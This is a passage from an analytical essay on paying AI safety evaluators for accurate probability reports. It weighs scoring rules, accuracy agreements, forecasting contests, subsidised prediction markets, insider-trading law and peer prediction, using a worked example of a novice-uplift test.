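| Average pay with the test | | $40,000 | $40,000 | $97,000 |
| Average pay for repeating the prior or guessing | | nothing | nothing | $57,000 |

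The bet costs the funder more than twice the price of the test, but the evaluator never owes anything. To achieve the same result with the quadratic rule, the funder would have to set the maximum payment at $716,000 and would pay $641,000 on average.

A serious weakness of the bet is that it pays the same for a report of 0.21 as for one of 0.53, so an evaluator who wants to please the developer can play down a bad result without losing any payment. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper rule solves this in theory. In practice, a small amount may not be enough to counter outside pressure.

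Suppose an evaluator is paid under the quadratic contract in the table and expects to gain $1,000 in future business from the developer for each percentage point she takes off her reported risk. She will report a probability about 7 points below what she believes. The quadratic rule penalizes small lies lightly because the penalty depends on the square of the error, so a lie half as large costs only a quarter as much. If the rule makes up only a tenth of the contract, the same incentive would lower her report by 70 points if nothing else limited it. In the combined contract, the bet would keep her from going below 0.20, because a lower report could cost her the $286,000.

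The funder also needs to know the prior to set the odds. Small errors do little harm. If the funder thinks the prior is 0.25 when it is 0.20, the reward for running the test falls from 14.0% of the maximum payment to 12.7%. But if it sets the odds at 0.55, running the test earns the evaluator nothing extra, because even a positive result wouldn't change her answer.

### Several claims and unknown tests

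Most evaluations cover several claims. Li and colleagues show that scoring each claim separately and averaging the scores can give an evaluator very little incentive to investigate. Suppose she investigates ten unrelated claims, each with a prior probability of one half, and has a 10% chance of learning the truth about each. If the funder splits its maximum payment equally among ten bets, one on each claim, her work raises her expected pay by only 5% of that maximum.

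Suppose the funder instead lets her choose one claim and bases her whole payment on it. She has a 65% chance of having learned the truth about at least one claim, and if she has, her chance of winning rises from a half to certainty. Doing the work now raises her expected payment by about 33% of the maximum, more than six times as much as under averaging. Scoring her only on the claim where she expects to earn the most, which tends to be the one where her finding is most surprising, always achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive. Averaging can fall short of the best possible incentive by a factor as large as the number of claims.

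Li and colleagues designed the rule with peer grading in mind, where students earn marks for reviewing one another's work and the most valuable thing a reviewer can spot is a rare mistake. The rule would also suit a search for unusual flaws in an AI model. It is less suitable for a regulator who needs a reliable answer on all ten claims, because the evaluator has little reason to assess more than one of them carefully.

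The funder may also not know what kind of test the evaluator can run. Chen and Yu (2021) study this case in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, using a curve of the evaluator's expected earnings at each probability she might believe. A rule is proper exactly when it comes from a curve that never bends downwards. Her reward for running a test is the average height of the curve at her possible posteriors minus its height at the prior. A funder who knows the prior should therefore put a sharp bend in the curve at the prior, which gives the V shape of the simple bet.

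A funder who is less sure should spread the bend out. If it can list the tests the evaluator might have, a computer can quickly find the curve with the best worst case, and this curve consists of straight segments. The familiar rules become optimal when an evaluator refines her estimate in many small steps. If the funder knows little about how she learns, the quadratic rule is the best smooth rule. If she learns from repeated pass-or-fail trials, such as running a model on the same task many times, the logarithmic rule is best. One more trial barely moves an estimate that is already close to 0 or 1, and the logarithmic curve compensates by bending most sharply there.

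However, Chen and Yu limit an honest evaluator's expected earnings but not her possible losses, so their case for the logarithmic rule doesn't help an evaluator who can't afford to lose $430,000.

### Accuracy agreements

The simple bet gives the evaluator $57,000 more than the test costs. The funder can recover this by charging her $57,000 for the contract. She then loses at most $97,000, including the cost of the test, compared with $470,000 under the logarithmic rule.

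Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, has proposed a similar contract called an accuracy agreement. The client publishes a list of questions, a prior for each and a payment formula, such as $10,000 for each bit of improvement over the prior. It then sells the agreement to the highest bidder. Someone who expects to earn $25,000 from her forecasts might bid $23,000. If she wins, she submits her forecasts, and when the answers are known, the client or an agreed third party scores them and pays her. In some versions she can update her forecasts or sell the agreement to someone else.

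With an auction, the client doesn't have to know what the work costs. In the example above, an evaluator who could run the novice test for $25,000 would value the bet at $72,000, so she could outbid one who needed $40,000. But an evaluator who overestimates her own test could outbid both. The client would lose little money, since the evaluator has paid up front, but it would get a worse evaluation.

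Bidders also need cash, so Gooen suggests that a client could give trusted bidders part of their pay as a fixed fee and the rest as an agreement. He describes the idea as early and speculative, and thinks American gambling law may be the first obstacle. The client would also have to write and settle the questions, which forecasting firms often do themselves. He recommends starting with contracts under about $5,000.

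A winning bidder can't evaluate an AI model without access to it, so an auction for a test of an unreleased model only makes sense if the developer agrees beforehand to give access to whoever wins.

### Prizes for the most accurate evaluator

A funder could give a single prize, or its next contract, to the evaluator with the best score instead of paying every evaluator for accuracy. Witkowski and colleagues note that most real forecasting contests work this way, partly because one big prize attracts more attention than many small payments. But this can let evaluators improve their chance of winning by misreporting what they believe, even if the scores come from a proper rule.

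*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the event happens, Bob has the best score and wins. If it doesn't, Charlie wins. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can win only by exaggerating. If she reported 0 or 1, she would win half the time.

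In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data science platform Kaggle to predict the results of college basketball games. He later explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and had chosen the entry most likely to win a prize. An evaluator competing for a contract could similarly try to improve her chances by taking a more extreme position on a model's safety than her rivals.

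Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can be strictly truthful if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner, so they add a lottery. The organiser scores each contestant between 0 and 1. Each of the n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which the organiser raises or lowers by 1/n times the difference between her score and the average score of the others. She can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which means reporting honestly. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because she either wins or she doesn't.

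With quadratic scores, Alice would have a 39% chance of winning, and Bob and Charlie about 31% each. That is fairer than before, but the prize still usually goes to someone worse than Alice. Rewarding the best contestant gets harder as the number of contestants, n, grows, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n.

If there are many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. This version gives everyone a reason to report honestly only if the events are unrelated, which is doubtful for claims about the same model.

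The main drawback is that the lottery needs many events, something like a million for 100 forecasters in the original analysis. Frongillo and colleagues reduced the requirement so that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of contestants instead of its square, and showed that this lottery can't do much better. By their formula, about 10,000 settled claims are enough to be 90% sure that the winner among five evaluators has an average squared error within 0.1 of the best. If everyone could be trusted to report honestly, about 800 would be enough.

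They also offer a compromise, in which contestants may gain by distorting their reports slightly but never by exaggerating a lot. The number of settled claims it requires grows with the number of contestants no faster than it would if everyone were honest. All these figures are worst-case guarantees, so real contests may need fewer claims. But independent evaluators are unlikely to have more than a few dozen settled claims to compare, so for now it is better to pay each evaluator for her own accuracy.

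### Turning a report into a probability

Scoring rules require numerical probabilities, but most evaluators report their findings in prose. A sentence like "we found no strong evidence of deception" could mean a 1% or a 20% chance that the model is deceptive, and an evaluator could later claim that she meant either. The simplest remedy is to require a probability for each claim, along with a date and a method for settling it. The claim should concern the model as tested, so that a later fix doesn't count against a correct warning.

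An evaluator can also report how strong her evidence is and leave the prior to the reader. In the novice test, a positive result is 4.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1.125, or a probability of 0.53. A reader with a different prior can multiply her own odds by 4.5. The funder can still score the resulting probability, so an evaluator who overstates the strength of her test will lose money on average.

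Language models might help extract probabilities from text. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, develops ElicitationGPT, which uses a language model to summarise written reviews and answer questions about them so that a proper scoring rule can be applied. Wu evaluated it on peer grading and warns that reviewers can manipulate a model that grades their text directly. A funder would have to be even more careful with safety reports, which are longer and more technical and whose writers have more to gain. Asking the evaluator for her probability is cheaper and less open to dispute.

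### Who sets the prior

The prior affects how much the evaluator earns. If the funder sets it at 0.50 when every expert would say 0.20, she can report 0.20 without running the test and expect to make about $44,000 at $158,000 per bit. The funder would be paying for something it could have learned by asking the experts. An auction would limit the waste, because bidders who can all see this profit will bid more for the contract.

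The Future Fund used the probabilities of one employee, Beckstead, as the prior. That makes sense if the aim is to improve Beckstead's decisions, but a public funder would do better to ask several forecasters with no stake in the result and record their answers before the evaluator sees the model. The prior could also be a market price or the previous evaluator's report, the latter being the idea behind market scoring rules.

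A funder can also estimate the prior from past cases, if there are enough of them. Li and colleagues show that it takes about 1,200 comparable cases to estimate a prior to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. No funder has 1,200 settled claims about whether AI models help novices in the laboratory, so the prior will depend mostly on judgment.

The developer knows the most about its model and may want to set the prior itself. It would probably choose a low one to make the model look safe. If the developer also pays the evaluator, understating the risk costs it money. If it set the prior at 0.05 when outsiders believe 0.20, an evaluator who shares their view would expect to earn about $32,000 just for reporting 0.20. The developer avoids this cost if someone else pays the evaluator.

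## Prediction markets as a source of pay

A prediction market could provide both the prior and the payment. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true and nothing if it is false. When a contract costs 20 cents, the traders as a group are treating the claim as about 20% likely. An evaluator whose test comes out positive can buy contracts before she publishes. If her test comes out negative, she can buy the opposite contracts, which pay $1 if the claim is false.

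An evaluator who earns money by trading on her test results doesn't need anyone to commission her work or judge its quality. She does need someone to sell her contracts, and few people want to trade with someone who may have just tested the model. Robin Hanson's solution is an automated trader that always quotes a price, with a sponsor who agrees to cover its losses.

### How the automated trader sets its prices

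*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) builds this trader from the logarithmic scoring rule. Anyone can replace the market's current probability with her own. Once the outcome is known, she receives the score for her probability and pays the score for the one she replaced, so she makes money if hers was closer to the truth.

In practice, people do this by buying contracts. Let x be the number of "true" contracts the automated trader has sold and y the number of "false" ones. Before trading starts, the sponsor chooses an amount of money, b. The cost function is

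C(x, y) = b ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)),

and a purchase costs as much as it raises C. The price of a "true" contract is

e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)).

The prices of the two kinds of contract always add up to $1. Buying "true" contracts raises their price, and a trader has to buy more of them to raise it by a given amount when b is larger. If both counts start at zero, each kind of contract opens at 50 cents. To open "true" contracts at 20 cents, the sponsor starts the count of "false" contracts at 1.39b instead of zero.

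Someone who moves the price from p to r and keeps her contracts makes a profit of

- b ln(r/p) if the claim is true
- b ln[(1 − r)/(1 − p)] if the claim is false.

If she raised the price, the second amount is negative. If one person moves the price from 0.20 to 0.35 and another moves it from 0.35 to 0.53, together they earn the same total as one person would have earned by moving it from 0.20 to 0.53. The sponsor's loss therefore depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade.

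In a market that opens at 0.20, the sponsor can lose at most b ln(1/0.20), or 1.61b. Opening at 0.50 would lower this limit to 0.69b. However, Hanson shows that the sponsor's expected loss is lowest if it opens the market at the probability it believes. Otherwise it pays the first trader to correct the price.

### The novice test with b = $100,000

In the novice test, a positive result should move the price from 0.20 to 0.53 and a negative one should move it to 0.03. With b at $100,000, the evaluator's trades look like this:

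| Result | Contracts she buys | What she pays, and loses if wrong | Profit if right | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 150,000 "true" | $53,000 | $97,000 | $26,600 |
| Negative | 208,000 "false" | $189,000 | $19,000 | $12,900 |

Since 34% of tests come out positive, her expected profit is about $17,600. To cover a test that costs $40,000, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $228,000. With only one trader, the market is identical to a logarithmic contract, so her possible gains and losses would then be the same as under the contract that pays $158,000 per bit, including the 2% chance of losing $430,000.

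A market does let her trade less than her result justifies. Suppose she has only $50,000 to stake. After a negative result, she can push the price down only to 0.16, although she believes the probability is 0.03. Her expected profit over both results falls to about $22,000, which is less than the test costs. The market also gives the audience a worse estimate than she could have given by telling them her probability.

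Her money is also tied up until the claim is settled. If that takes two years, $430,000 in a savings account at 5% would earn her about $44,000, which is as much as she can win on a negative result. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, she would do better not to trade.

An evaluator could get her money out sooner by selling her contracts after she publishes, but this brings back the incentive to exaggerate. If she buys contracts from other traders at 20 cents and an alarming report lifts the price to 80 cents, she can sell them for four times what she paid before anyone finds out whether the report was right. A sponsor should therefore require evaluators to keep their contracts until the claim is settled, even though this makes the scheme harder for small organisations to afford.

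### Who would fund the subsidy

With b at $228,000 and an opening price of 0.20, the sponsor must be able to lose up to $367,000. On average it pays the evaluator $40,000. If trading stays open until everyone knows the answer, the sponsor pays an average of another $74,000 to the traders who move the price the rest of the way. Some of them may have done useful research, but others will only have read the news. The sponsor can save much of this money by closing the market soon after the evaluation appears.

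The 2026 proposal *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* suggests that AI developers, large technology companies and philanthropic donors should fund the markets. They have the money and want the information. A developer would have less control as a sponsor than as an evaluator's client, because the automated trader pays for good and bad news by the same formula and sells to anyone. But the developer could still choose which claims to open markets on, and leave out those that might embarrass it. A pooled fund or a government would be a better sponsor, for the same reasons that either would be a better source of fees.

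*Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two forecasting markets funded by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder. DAGGRE ran from 2011 to 2013, with about 300 users a month and about 100 claims on foreign events at a time. SciCast was to cover about 1,000 claims on science and technology. DAGGRE paid its users without regard to their performance, and the plan for SciCast was to pay its users nothing. These projects are a precedent for government funding of a market, but they don't show that trading profits can support evaluators.

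### Markets on whether findings replicate

The best evidence that traders can judge research comes from four projects that ran markets on whether published findings would replicate. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the first, on psychology. Colin Camerer and colleagues ran one on experimental economics and another on social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*, and Forsell and colleagues ran a second on psychology. The organisers gave the traders, who were mostly academics, tokens to trade with and converted the traders' winnings into money. Hanson's automated trader set the prices.

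Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled the results in *Predicting replicability*. They counted a market as correct if its final price was at least 0.50 for a finding that replicated or below 0.50 for one that didn't. They also compared the markets with a survey the participants had answered before trading.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average final price | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
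|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber and colleagues, psychology | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Camerer and colleagues, economics | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Forsell and colleagues, psychology | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
| Camerer and colleagues, social science | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |

The traders were too optimistic overall. About a third of the findings they expected to replicate did not, while only three of the 31 they expected to fail did replicate. The markets were right more often than the surveys, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The markets' average error was significantly smaller (0.384 compared with 0.423) because market prices were further from 0.50 than the average survey answers.

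A much simpler method is about as accurate as a market at predicting whether a finding will replicate. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings replicated if the original p-value was 0.005 or less, compared with 28% of the others. (A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect.) These rates imply that using this cutoff alone to predict replication would also have been right about 73% of the time. Market prices were more closely correlated with the outcomes than the cutoff was (0.58 compared with 0.46), so the traders had some information beyond it. But a sponsor should check what it can learn for free before it pays for a market.

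The markets also achieved 65% of their eventual reduction in error within the first hour, which is too little time for anyone to run an experiment. The traders were mostly contributing what they already knew or could see in the papers. This is good evidence that a market can collect existing knowledge, but very little evidence that it will pay people to find something new, which is the work evaluators need to be paid for.

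### How much people bet on AI

Around the start of 2025, Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, had about 25 markets on AI, most with little money in them. It spent about $17,000 a day on rewards for people who offered to trade, but only $5 a day on the market on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One active trader tried to raise $55,000 to give ten AI markets rewards of $30 a day for six months. That is about $5,500 per market, or about a seventh of the cost of the $40,000 test.

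Rewards like these also differ from Hanson's subsidy because they go to people who offer to trade, and an evaluator profits at those people's expense. Unlike Hanson's automated trader, these people can withdraw their offers if they suspect that someone is about to trade on a new test result.

By 2026, tens of billions of dollars a year were passing through platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi, according to Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită*. That figure covers every topic, and AI's share is unclear. Some AI markets can now take large bets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser.

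Bets on product launches don't pay for safety research. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* criticizes Polymarket for asking coarse questions about AI, such as which company will have the best model by the end of June. The forecasting site Metaculus offers $35,000 in prizes for its tournament on how AI will affect jobs, which is less than the cost of one novice test.

The proposal suggests four conditions for a workable contract. Anyone should be able to check the answer, the data should keep appearing in the same form, no trader should be able to influence the outcome, and enough people should care about the question. "This model gives novices material help" fails the first condition as worded. A better contract would pay out if a randomised trial of a stated size found that novices with the model completed at least twice as many tasks as those without it. Evaluators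 could then earn money by trading on cheap tests that predicted the expensive trial's result. Someone would still have to fund the trial, unless the sponsor used a more speculative design that settles the market without observing the answer.

A subsidy makes thin trading less of a problem. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* explains that his method works as an ordinary scoring rule with one trader and as a market with many. The replication markets worked with an average of 76 trades each, and one had only 26. But the price in a thin market may still be one person's unchecked opinion.

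### When someone else trades first

A market pays the first person to trade on a piece of information, who may not be the person who did the work. If the price has already reached 0.53 when the evaluator gets her positive result, she earns nothing from it and has spent $40,000. The first trader might be an employee of the developer who read an internal report for free.

Sometimes a sponsor should want this, because there is no need to pay for a test if someone can work out the answer from public information. But if evaluators expect leaks, they will stop running tests they have to fund from trading profits.

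OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, a data firm flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events at the company, including the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. If the bets on the launch of OpenAI's browser also came from insiders, other traders paid them for news that would have been public within hours, which helps almost nobody make a better decision.

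A sponsor can protect the evaluator by letting her trade before anyone else. It could sign a contract with her at the opening price and open the market to the public only after she has traded. This makes the market less open, because the sponsor has to choose an evaluator, but she can be fairly sure of being paid for what she finds.

### Trading on confidential access

An evaluator with special access to a model might be barred from trading altogether. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the United States, treats it as fraud to trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to the source. National Law Review's *Insider Predicting?* explains that an agreement or understanding can create such a duty. But trading on your own information is not insider trading, according to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*.

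An evaluator who tests a public model through her own account has a good legal case that she can trade on the result, if she hasn't agreed otherwise. If she signs terms like those OpenAI released in 2025, which classify an assessor's work product as confidential, she probably can't trade on it without permission. So the evaluators who know the most about unreleased models are the least able to earn money from prediction markets.

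The CFTC had brought four such cases by October 2026, three for insider trading and one for manipulation. In the first, prosecutors accuse Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an American soldier who had signed a non-disclosure agreement, of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 26 October a federal court refused to dismiss the charges and ruled that the relevant law covers trading on misappropriated information, as Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports. The court left for trial whether his contracts were "swaps", the type of financial contract on which the CFTC's authority depends. He has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection was due to begin in December.

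The second case is closer to an AI evaluator's position because it involves a company's secrets. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026) reports that prosecutors say Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, used an internal tool to learn whom Google would list as the most searched people of 2025. Google said that any employee could use the tool but that betting on the information was a serious breach of its policies. Wide access to information inside a company therefore doesn't guarantee that an evaluator may trade on it.

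An evaluator who buys contracts and then publishes an exaggerated report could be accused of manipulation. The CFTC made a similar accusation against George Santos, a former congressman, who allegedly bet on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while making misleading statements about his plans. It accused him of manipulation instead of insider trading because the information was his own, and he settled.

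Kalshi bans people from trading on any outcome they can influence, directly or indirectly, according to Katten's *Know The Outcome?* (2026). For example, METR couldn't bet there on what its own report would conclude. Government testers are even more restricted, because American law specifically bars federal employees from trading on non-public information they get through their jobs.

A developer could agree in advance to let an evaluator trade. That might remove the breach of duty, but it is untested in court and relying on it would be risky. A simpler solution is to pay her privately under a scoring rule, which gives her the same incentives without selling anything to the public. Open markets are better suited to models that anyone can test.

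US rules on prediction markets are still changing. In November 2026, the CFTC sent a final rule on its oversight of the markets to the White House for review (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*). In December, it proposed standards for the markets' incentive programmes (Jarvis and Keely, 2026, *CFTC Proposes Prediction Market Incentive, Marketing Rules*). Depending on the details, the standards could affect how sponsors subsidise trading.

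### Traders with a stake in the decision

Some traders may care more about a decision based on the price than about their trading profit. Suppose a regulator requires a developer to add a $3 million safeguard whenever the price is above 0.30, and an evaluator's positive result has just raised it to 0.53. With b at $228,000, the developer could push the price down to 0.29 by spending about $137,000 on "false" contracts. If the true probability is 0.53, the developer would lose $28,500 on average, about a hundredth of the cost of the safeguard.

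The usual reply is that manipulation attracts honest traders, because anyone who trusts the evaluator's result can push the price back up and expect to make the $28,500 that the developer lost. This works only if such traders are watching and have enough money, and the developer could afford to push the price down again many times. The regulator would do better to ban the developer from trading and to read the evaluator's report as well as the price.

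Evaluators can have outside stakes too. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, by Wüthrich, York and Parkes, studies experts who advise a decision-maker but would gain or lose from the decision. In their example, a city asks climate scientists about hurricane risk to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the scientists have ties to construction companies, and others own property that a barrier would make less valuable.

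They prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew what the experts really believed. As with the evaluator who hoped for future business from the developer, even a small outside stake makes some lying worthwhile. If the city's spending rises in proportion to the experts' average estimate, the worst distortion is roughly

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

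where γ is the experts' total outside stake, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is how steeply spending rises with their estimate, and n is the number of experts. Doubling the budget halves the distortion. Making the decision twice as sensitive to the estimate quadruples it.

Wüthrich and colleagues propose a scheme that gets close to this limit. It rewards accuracy most at the probabilities where a change in the experts' reports would most change the decision. In the regulator's case, that would mean paying the most for accuracy around 0.30, since it matters little whether the reported risk is 0.70 or 0.80. The regulator could also phase in its requirements as the probability rises from, say, 0.20 to 0.40, so that a small lie would have less effect, but it would then respond less strongly to honest warnings too.

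Bribes are easier to deal with than stakes the experts already have. In the model, a construction company offers each expert a share of whatever the city spends. The company therefore owes the experts a share even of spending that would have happened anyway, but it gains only from the increase its bribes cause. If the budget for accuracy payments is large enough, that increase is too small to justify any bribe, and the experts report honestly.

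The formula also suggests that consulting more experts reduces the distortion, unless each new expert brings an equal stake of her own. In that case, γ grows as fast as n and the distortion stays the same. By this measure, ten evaluators who all hope for the developer's next contract can distort the decision as much as one such evaluator.

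## Rewards when the truth is never established

Scoring rules and prediction markets pay an evaluator only after someone has settled whether her claim was true, and many claims about AI are never settled.

Some findings concern very rare harms. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has raised the yearly risk of a catastrophic epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, the figures given by the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert. Even if she is right, the average wait for such an epidemic is 67 years, and a logarithmic scoring rule would take a little money from her in almost every one of those years. If an epidemic did come, investigators might never learn whether the model contributed to it.

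Other claims depend on judgement. Two careful people can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model was being deceptive, or whether it gave a novice "material" help. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives similar examples from other fields, such as whether a policy worked or whether a post is misinformation.

Some claims become untestable because somebody acted on them. If a developer fixes a flaw after a warning, nobody can observe what would have happened without the fix.

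### When a correct warning looks wrong

Suppose the claim is "this model will cause a serious incident within a year of release", and the developer adds an effective safeguard whenever the reported probability is above 0.30. An evaluator gets a positive test result and now puts the probability of an incident without the safeguard at 0.53. She is paid under the logarithmic contract, at $158,000 per bit of improvement on a prior of 0.20.

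If the evaluator reports 0.53, the developer adds the safeguard, no incident happens, and she owes $121,000. If she reports 0.29, the developer does nothing, and she makes about $32,000 on average. The contract therefore rewards her for understating the danger just enough that the developer doesn't add the safeguard.

Cancelling the contract whenever the developer adds the safeguard doesn't solve this, because she would earn nothing for reporting 0.53 but still make $32,000 for reporting 0.29.

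Economists have met the same problem in decision markets, where people forecast what would happen under each possible action and someone uses the forecasts to choose. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the person choosing must leave some chance of taking every action. For example, the developer could commit to leaving out the safeguard in a random 1% of the cases where it would normally add one. It would score the evaluator only when it released the model without the safeguard, and would divide her payment by the chance of that happening, which means multiplying it by 100 after a warning. Her average pay would then be the same as if the developer always ignored her, so honesty would again be her best strategy.

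This can be affordable when the stakes are low. In the earlier example, where a $3 million safeguard prevents a $10 million loss, the developer gives up an average of $2.3 million when it ignores a warning, so ignoring 1% of warnings costs it an average of $23,000 per warning. The evaluator faces a greater risk, since a false alarm could now cost her $12.1 million.

But this remedy is unacceptable for dangerous systems. If a warning is 53% likely to be right and the incident would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of ignoring the warning to settle a contract means an average of 530 deaths per warning. Evaluators would also doubt that any developer or regulator would actually ignore a warning as promised, and if they expect the promise to be broken, they lose the incentive to be honest.

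A safer option is to keep a copy of the model from before the fix and investigate it in a contained setting. This works for claims about what a model can do, such as whether it helps novices in a laboratory, but less well for claims about how millions of users would have behaved. A thorough investigation is also expensive, so a funder can't run one for every claim.

### Checking a few claims at random

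A funder can cut the cost of investigation by checking only a few claims, chosen at random after the reports are in. If a deep check costs $200,000, checking 100 claims would cost $20 million, while checking five would cost $1 million. The funder then has to multiply the payments on those five by 20 to keep the average incentive the same.

A 2019 experiment tested part of this idea by having forecasters predict what the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would conclude about a book's claims after investigating them. A related proposal is to open a market on many claims, have a trusted person evaluate a few of them, and pay forecasters based on those results. One person's slow work could then give forecasters an incentive to be accurate across a large number of quick forecasts.

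The arrangement suits quick forecasts better than expensive tests. Under the $158,000-per-bit contract, the worst loss would rise to $8.6 million. Someone who could get equally good information from an hour's reading, for $100 instead of $40,000, would need a contract only 1/400 as large. Her worst loss would then be $21,500, which is still a lot to risk for an hour's work.

Forecasters in such a scheme are predicting the checker's verdict, which may differ from the truth. If the checker misjudges 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, an evaluator who thinks a claim has a 0.03 probability of being true should report 0.12. Readers can correct for this if they know the checker's error rate. But if the checker is lenient towards a particular developer, forecasters will make money by being lenient too.

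### Closeness to the median

If nobody can check even a few claims, the funder can only compare evaluators with one another. The simplest scheme pays those whose results are close to everyone else's. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this in *InfiCoEvalChain* for benchmark scores, which vary from run to run. On HumanEval, a programming test, they found that one model's score typically varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 1.67 points) than scores varied among the top ten models on the leaderboard (0.91).

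In their system, evaluators put down a deposit and test the model on their own hardware. Each publishes a coded version of her score that she can't change later, and they reveal the scores only once everyone has committed. An evaluator with score s then gets the weight

w = exp[−(s − M)² / 2σ²],

where M is the median score and σ is between 1 and 1.5 times the typical distance from it. The evaluators share a fixed pool of 100 tokens in proportion to their weights.

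Suppose four evaluators run the standard test and get 70, 71, 72 and 73. A fifth suspects that the model saw the questions in training, so she rewrites them and gets 50. The median is 71 and the typical distance from it is 1 point. Even with the most generous σ, the fifth evaluator gets almost nothing. If she had reported 71, she would have received 25 tokens. Hiding the scores until everyone has committed doesn't help, because she can easily guess the standard test's result or look up the score the developer published.

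Yang and colleagues expect evaluators to converge on the truth because it is the natural thing to agree on. But the developer's published score is at least as natural, and copying it takes no effort. If all five evaluators copied it, the typical distance would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, but any sensible fix would pay them equally for doing no work.

In a simulation, about 3% of evaluators received almost nothing, which Yang and colleagues present as successful outlier detection. But these evaluators were runs of the same benchmarks on different hardware and settings, so there is no sign that any of them was dishonest. Pooling many runs made scores much steadier, but steady scores can still be wrong. The model Qwen-3-14B, for example, averaged 43 on the LiveCodeBench programming test under the new system and 55 under the old one. The settings differed, so either score could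 be defensible, and we can't use the smaller spread to decide between them.

Closeness to the median is a bad basis for paying independent evaluators, because the most valuable result is often one that nobody else found. It is a reasonable way to catch a faulty run when everyone is supposed to be doing the same thing.

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, found a way to compare people without simply rewarding agreement. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good, satisfying 85% of customers, or bad, satisfying 45%. A dissatisfied customer should still think there is a 54% chance that the next customer will be satisfied. If the organiser pays her for matching the next review, she will say that she was satisfied.

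Miller and colleagues instead use her review to predict the next one. If she says she was dissatisfied, the organiser calculates a 54% chance that the next customer will be satisfied. If she says she was satisfied, it calculates 71%. The organiser then scores this prediction against the next customer's review with a proper scoring rule. A dissatisfied customer expects a logarithmic score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies, so she does better by being honest. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust that the organiser is using the right probabilities.

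The funder could use the same method to pay two evaluators who run the novice test separately, with independent errors. If one gets a positive result, the chance that the other does too rises from 34% to 57%. On average, each result provides only 0.087 bits of information about the other, compared with 0.253 bits about the model. To cover a $40,000 test, the funder would therefore have to pay each evaluator about $462,000 per bit.

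| Reports | Chance if both are honest | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 19% | +$345,000 |
| Both negative | 51% | +$110,000 |
| One of each | 29% | −$287,000 |

These payments average $40,000, but honest evaluators would owe money 29% of the time. The two evaluators could also skip the test and agree to always report the same result, which would earn them $110,000 each if that result is negative or $345,000 each if it is positive. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that neither evaluator gains by lying if the other is honest, but the dishonest equilibria pay much more here.

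Srinivasan and colleagues say the usual solution is to compare reports across many similar tasks. A funder could measure how often two evaluators' reports agree when they cover the same model, then subtract how often they agree when they cover different models. Honest evaluators running the novice test would agree 71% of the time on the same model and 55% on different ones, for a score of 16 points. Evaluators who always reported a negative result would agree 100% of the time in both cases and score zero.

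But evaluators can still coordinate on something irrelevant. If they reported a positive result for every model whose name began with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and half the models had such names, they would score 50 points, more than three times their score for honest reports. More likely, they would judge each model by its developer's reputation, and they might not need to discuss it. The method also requires many comparable models, and evaluators who share a flawed test will agree on its errors.

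Srinivasan and colleagues report that experiments with peer prediction have had mixed results. Peer prediction may work reasonably well for routine tests by evaluators who don't know one another, but it would be risky to rely on it in a field as small as AI evaluation.

### Scoring written reports by shared information

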